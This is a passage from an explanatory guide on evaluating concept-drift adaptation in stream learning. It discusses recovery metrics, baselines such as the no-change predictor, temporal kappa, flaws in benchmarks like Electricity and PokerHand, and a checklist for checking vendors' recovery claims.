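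**3. The length of a stay is best measured in labelled rows,** because relearning depends on those. If the operator labels one row in ten, the illustrative learner above needs 5,000 rows to catch up instead of 500, and recall saves about 700 errors per return instead of 70. Late labels reduce the gain from recall, because recall based on labels cannot start until they arrive. If labels come three batches late instead of one, the gain on a stay of 500 rows falls from 14 points to 11. If they come after the stay ends, there is no gain. The system can still use a calendar or another known cause of the change to choose which concept to restore.

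One way to measure how often old conditions return is to train a model on each past period and test it on every later one. A period counts as a return if an old model does nearly as well on it as a model trained on that period's own data. Familiar class names are not enough to establish a return. More than half of the malware families in each year of the LAMDA data had appeared before, but some of them had changed in the meantime.

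**5. Calculate the gain.** Multiply the errors saved per return by the share of stays that are returns, and divide by the average length of a stay. For the learner that saves 70 errors per return, this gives:

| Rows per stay | Every stay is a return | Half are returns | One in ten is a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 points | 7 points | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 3.5 points | 1.75 points | 0.35 points |
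| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.35 points | 0.07 points |

**6. Decide.** If the gain is below about one point, a longer window is the better option to try first, since it beat MICE by about that much or less on most real streams and used fewer resources. If the gain is several points, the next step is to check that the changes are sharp enough to detect and that most stays in a concept last for at least a few hundred labelled rows. Otherwise the stored data will mix concepts and may do harm. The operator must also be allowed to keep the rows. Zhan and colleagues point out that records of electricity use can reveal private behaviour, so the operator may have to store models or summary statistics instead.

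If these conditions hold, the next step is to replay the past data once more, comparing a method that recalls old models and has a safeguard with a plain window that takes the same computing time. This means choosing the settings on one part of the data and comparing the two methods on a later part in which earlier concepts return several times.

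## Testing whether an ensemble has recovered

An operator can compare two ensembles by replaying past data and plotting each one's accuracy over time. Averaging accuracy over the chunks after a drift can hide whether either ensemble has recovered.

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 70% | 85% | 93% | 95% | 85.75% |
| Ensemble B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 85.75% |

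If a model trained on plentiful data of the new concept reaches 95% accuracy, ensemble A has recovered by the fourth chunk, while ensemble B is ten points short and not improving. If each chunk has 500 examples, the concept lasts ten chunks, and both ensembles stay at their last measured accuracy, A makes 185 more errors than the well-trained model and B makes 485 more.

Averages over a whole stream hide even more. A's temporary loss totals 37 points, which lowers the mean over 100 chunks by only 0.37 points.

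### Depth, time and final level

Three measurements describe a recovery better than the mean does:

- **Depth of the drop:** the accuracy just before the drift minus the lowest accuracy after it.
- **Time to regain a set level:** the number of labelled examples from the drift until accuracy reaches that level and stays there.
- **Final level:** the accuracy late in the new concept, compared with that of a reference model trained on several thousand examples of the same concept and tested on others.

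Accuracy before the drift is a poor substitute for the reference model, because the new concept may be easier or harder than the old one. In the threshold example, the fixed classifier still scores 90.5% when θ moves from 10 to 9, so a rule that counts 90% of the earlier accuracy as recovery would classify it as recovered at once, even though it has learned nothing. Verma and colleagues, who used such a rule on one stream, warn that the later drifts in their loan data lead to easier concepts and are less informative.

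The measured depth of an accuracy drop and the measured recovery time depend on how many examples go into each accuracy figure. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% for only 200 examples, accuracy over a window of 1,000 examples falls only to 90%. Short windows are noisy, so a single chunk can reach the recovery threshold by chance, and requiring several in a row is safer.

Tests must also count failures to recover. If a method recovers in 200 examples after each of three drifts but never recovers after four others, its average recovery time is 200 examples when the tester leaves out the failures. Reporting the share of drifts from which it recovered, here three of seven, makes the failures visible.

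Gunasekara and colleagues describe another measure, the Q statistic, which compares two methods' error rates:

Q = log(error rate of the baseline / error rate of the ensemble)

An ensemble with a 5% error rate has a Q of 1.1 against a baseline with a 15% error rate and 1.8 against one with a 30% error rate. Q therefore depends on the choice of baseline as much as cumulative accuracy gain does.

### Five baselines

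An ensemble can recover for reasons other than its design. The old concept may have returned, or the new one may be easy to learn. Each of the following baselines rules out one such explanation.

| Baseline | What it means if the ensemble is clearly better |
|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | Updating helped, and accuracy did not rise merely because the data became easier |
| No-change predictor | The ensemble does more than exploit runs of equal labels |
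| Window, with its length tuned on earlier data | The ensemble does more than ordinary retraining on recent examples |
| Reset at each alarm | The gain does not come only from dropping outdated data |
| Same ensemble without its pool of old models | Old knowledge contributed to the gain |

For the last baseline, the tester should replace the stored models with equally many models trained on recent data. Otherwise the baseline has fewer members, and part of the ensemble's lead may come from averaging more models.

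Every method in the comparison should be tested with the same label delay. Aguiar and colleagues note that most tests of stream learners provide every label, although many applications cannot. Delay can lower the scores of simple baselines too. On the weather stream in Verma and colleagues' tests, the no-change predictor scored 68.0% with immediate labels and 56.2% when labels arrived 100 examples late. Delaying labels for only some methods can therefore create or hide a lead.

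### Electricity and the last label

Electricity, the most popular real-world benchmark for drift, has 45,312 half-hourly records from the Australian state of New South Wales. Each record is labelled "up" or "down" depending on whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. Prices usually stay on one side of that average for hours, so the same label comes many times in a row.

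Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that repeating the last label scores 85.3%. The figure follows from the label frequencies in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013). "Down" makes up 58% of the labels and follows another "down" 87% of the time, while "up" follows another "up" 83% of the time:

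0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.853

If the labels were independent, the no-change predictor would score 0.58² + 0.42² = 51%. Žliobaitė ran eleven learners on the data, and only two beat the no-change predictor's actual score of 85.3%. Bifet and colleagues surveyed 16 published results and found only six above that score.

Repeated labels also make a useless drift detector look good. Žliobaitė considered a classifier that ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last reset, and resets at random alarms. Its accuracy is 58% with no alarms and 85% with an alarm after every example, and it rises with the number of alarms in between. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) reports that with real learners, too, methods that raised more alarms were usually more accurate, and that adapting without any test for drift ranked first or second.

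Chunk-based ensembles can fairly be defended against this criticism, because they receive labels only once per chunk and so do not know the last label for most of their predictions. With chunks of 500 half-hourly prices, the latest known label can be ten days old. A no-change predictor under the same rule would repeat one label for the whole chunk and would probably score close to 51%. So the 77.6% that AUE2 reached in Žliobaitė's runs and the 75.1% reported in DTEL's own preprint do not prove that these ensembles learned nothing.

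The reply holds only if labels really arrive in chunks. If the operator learns each label half an hour later, ignoring it loses accuracy that is easy to gain. The labels also follow a daily cycle, so when they arrive late, a better simple baseline would be to repeat the label from the same half-hour of the last labelled day.

An operator with immediate labels can add the last label to any classifier. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, multiply the classifier's probability for each label by

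P(label | last label) / P(label)

and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier gives "down" 60% on Electricity and the last label was "up". The products are 0.6 × 0.17/0.58 = 0.18 for "down" and 0.4 × 0.83/0.42 = 0.79 for "up", so the prediction changes to "up" with a probability of 82%.

### Temporal kappa

Bifet, Read and colleagues proposed a score that takes the no-change predictor as its zero point. They called it Kappa Plus, and later work calls it temporal kappa:

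κ_t = (p − p_nc) / (1 − p_nc)

Here p is the classifier's accuracy and p_nc is the accuracy of the no-change predictor, which repeats the last label. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one less accurate than the no-change predictor has a negative score.

In Verma and colleagues' tests, Adaptive Random Forest was 90.0% accurate on Electricity, so its κ_t is (0.900 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) = 0.32, meaning it made about a third fewer errors than the no-change predictor. Its ordinary kappa, which is measured against chance, would be about 0.80. A single adaptive Hoeffding tree was 83.9% accurate, but its κ_t is −0.10 because it made more errors than the no-change predictor.

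Temporal kappa can mislead in three situations:

- **Rare classes.** In a dataset on ozone pollution, 97% of the days are normal, and the no-change predictor scores 94%. A classifier that always answers "normal" has a κ_t of about 0.5, although its ordinary kappa is 0. Bifet, Read and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both.
- **Labels that almost always repeat.** If the no-change predictor scores 95%, a classifier with 80% accuracy has a κ_t of −3. Small differences in accuracy then become large differences in the score.
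- **Labels that alternate.** On Rialto, the webcam stream, the no-change predictor scores 0% because consecutive examples never show the same building, so κ_t equals accuracy. If the ten buildings always come in the same order, however, repeating the label from ten examples earlier would be right every time.

A low score for the no-change predictor therefore doesn't prove that the labels are independent. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) add that the no-change predictor and temporal kappa don't suit methods that work without labels, because both require labels.

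### Covertype, PokerHand and unexplained row orders

Covertype and PokerHand are nearly as popular as Electricity, but neither has a documented order in time. Covertype describes 581,012 squares of forest, each 30 metres wide, and the task is to predict each square's forest type. According to Souza and colleagues, the rows probably follow the squares' positions, so neighbouring rows tend to have the same type. The dataset includes neither the positions nor an explanation of the order. Any drift may therefore reflect only changes in location.

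The no-change predictor scores 95.1% on Covertype. DTEL's 91.8% is lower, although DTEL, like other chunk-based methods, did not have the last label.

In PokerHand, each row is a hand of five cards and the label is its rank, such as one pair or a flush. Every hand is equally likely at any time and the rules never change, so the original data contain no drift. On the original order, the no-change predictor scores 43%, as expected for independent hands. The version distributed with MOA, a widely used program for stream learning, orders the rows differently, and the same predictor scores 74.5% on it. Souza and colleagues found no explanation for the change. A result on PokerHand is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

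About half of all poker hands contain nothing of value, so a classifier that always predicts "nothing" is right about half the time. DTEL's accuracy of 51.2% is barely better.

A shortage of real data makes such problems worse. Souza and colleagues examined more than 150 papers from two decades and found that they relied on about 15 real datasets. Read and Žliobaitė add that many of the datasets in use are decades old and have very few inputs.

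When a comparison uses only three datasets, the choice of datasets can decide the result. Souza and colleagues paired naive Bayes with each of two drift detectors, DDM and CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the expected error rate. DDM did better on the Covertype, gas-sensor and ozone data, and CUSUM did better on the room-sensor, flight-delay and PokerHand data. The two were about equal on the weather, network-intrusion and internet-use data.

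### Streams with known drift

Nobody knows when the concept changes in the Electricity dataset, so recovery time cannot be measured on it. *AIBL* (2026) therefore reports only accuracy for this dataset. A fall in accuracy is not enough to locate a drift, because noisy data or a poorly trained model can also lower accuracy.

Souza and colleagues built the INSECTS streams to solve this problem. An optical sensor recorded the wingbeats of flying insects in chambers where the researchers varied the temperature from 20 to 40 °C. Most of the streams have six classes, one for each sex of three mosquito species. Temperature changes how fast the insects beat their wings, so the researchers arranged the real, labeled recordings in various artificial orders based on temperature, then removed the temperature from the data.

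One stream has 52,848 examples and changes suddenly after examples 14,352, 19,500, 33,240, 38,682 and 39,510. The last two changes are only 828 examples apart, so a method that needs 1,000 examples to recover cannot recover between them. Other versions change slowly or go through the temperature range three times. A tester who knows where the changes are can also measure a drift detector's delay, the share of drifts it misses, and the share of its alarms that don't correspond to a new drift.

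The recordings also show how much accuracy can improve when each concept has its own model. One random forest trained on data from six temperatures averaged 84% accuracy, while six forests trained on one temperature each averaged 90%. At 24 °C, the gap was 20 percentage points. A test of recovery needs reference models like these separate forests.

One INSECTS stream has its rows in random order and therefore contains no drift. It provides a useful check on the others.

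| Learner | Sudden drifts, balanced classes | Random order, no drift |
|---|---|---|
| No-change predictor | 29.0% | 13.1% |
| Single Hoeffding tree | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 74.3% | 70.5% |

Souza and colleagues suggest that the single tree did worse than the forest because it has no strategy for drift. But the forest led by 24 points with drift and by 26 without it. These gaps are not strictly comparable, because the stream without drift has 24 classes instead of six. Even so, much of the forest's lead may come from being a stronger learner, and readers cannot tell from the table how much comes from adapting.

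Gunasekara and colleagues list several other real datasets with clear recurring conditions, including mosquito recordings, spoken Arabic digits and handwriting. The FiCSUM tests used these three, but concepts recurred in those tests only because the researchers repeated the data.

### Concepts that return exactly

Artificial streams have known drift points and can be as long as the tester likes. But their generators often bring back exactly the same concept, which favours methods that store models. For example, Verma and colleagues' recurring stream cycles through the same three random decision trees, using each for 5,000 examples at a time.

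In the threshold example, if θ returns to 6 instead of 7, the model stored at θ = 7 is wrong on 6.5% of inputs. A new threshold learned from about 20 correctly labelled examples is more accurate on average. The stored model still helps for the first few predictions, but it has lost most of its advantage. Harder concepts take longer to relearn, so an imperfect stored model stays useful for longer.

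A fair test of reuse needs at least three kinds of artificial stream: one where concepts return exactly, one where they return slightly changed, and one where they never return. The last kind shows how much reuse hurts when old knowledge is useless. The changes should also fall at random positions, because stored rows went from helping MICE to hurting it when the changes no longer matched its fixed cuts.

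### Chunks are not independent trials

A standard test that treats a stream's chunks as independent trials can overstate the significance of one ensemble's wins over another. For example, if an ensemble beat its rival on 80 of 120 chunks, the result would be highly significant under such a test. But neighbouring chunks usually come from the same concept, and the models that predict them are nearly the same too, so an ensemble that happens to learn one concept well may win every chunk until the next drift.

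The correlation between chunks reduces the amount of evidence. If the difference in accuracy on one chunk has a correlation of r with the difference on the next, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, n chunks provide about as much evidence as

n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.8, 120 chunks are worth about 13, and the true standard error is three times what the standard test assumes.

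The natural unit for testing a claim about recovery is the drift. A stream with eight periods has seven drifts. If one ensemble recovers faster than another after six of them, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance 12.5% of the time.

Test-then-train evaluation usually runs one model once through a fixed order of examples. Bifet, de Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient online evaluation of big data stream classifiers*, point out that statistical significance can't be computed from a single model, and propose testing several at once. Testing several models shows how much their results vary, but they are all still tested on the same drifts in the same order. Souza and colleagues point to a method Žliobaitė proposed in 2014, which reorders the data in a controlled way while preserving the distribution within each stretch.

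New random seeds give independent runs of an artificial stream, but they show only how a method performs on that generator. The 15 artificial streams in DTEL's preprint came from five generators, so a ranking across all of them counts three versions of each task as separate evidence. Comparing methods across different tasks avoids this problem but requires enough streams. Verma and colleagues used nine, but their test needed at least ten to find a method significantly better, even if it won on all of them.

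### A checklist for claims of recovery

Suppose a vendor claims that its ensemble "recovers within 500 examples". An operator can check this claim, or a similar one in a paper, with these questions:

1. What accuracy counts as recovered, and does a reference model trained on the current concept set that level?
2. Are the 500 examples predictions or labels?
3. After what share of drifts did the ensemble recover at all?
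4. Which of the five baselines did the test include, and did all methods get their labels equally late?
5. What does the no-change predictor score on the same data?
6. Who put the rows in order, and how does anyone know when the concept changed?
7. Did old concepts return exactly, and did the same rows return with them?
8. Did the developers choose the settings on separate, earlier data? *AIBL* chose them on 5,000 early Electricity records and tested on the 35,312 that followed, whereas Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each malware classifier on its own test apps.
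9. How many independent streams and drifts support the claim?

If the vendor cannot answer these questions, the operator can ask for a trial on the operator's own past data. The trial would start with the model now in use and reveal each label only when it would have arrived.
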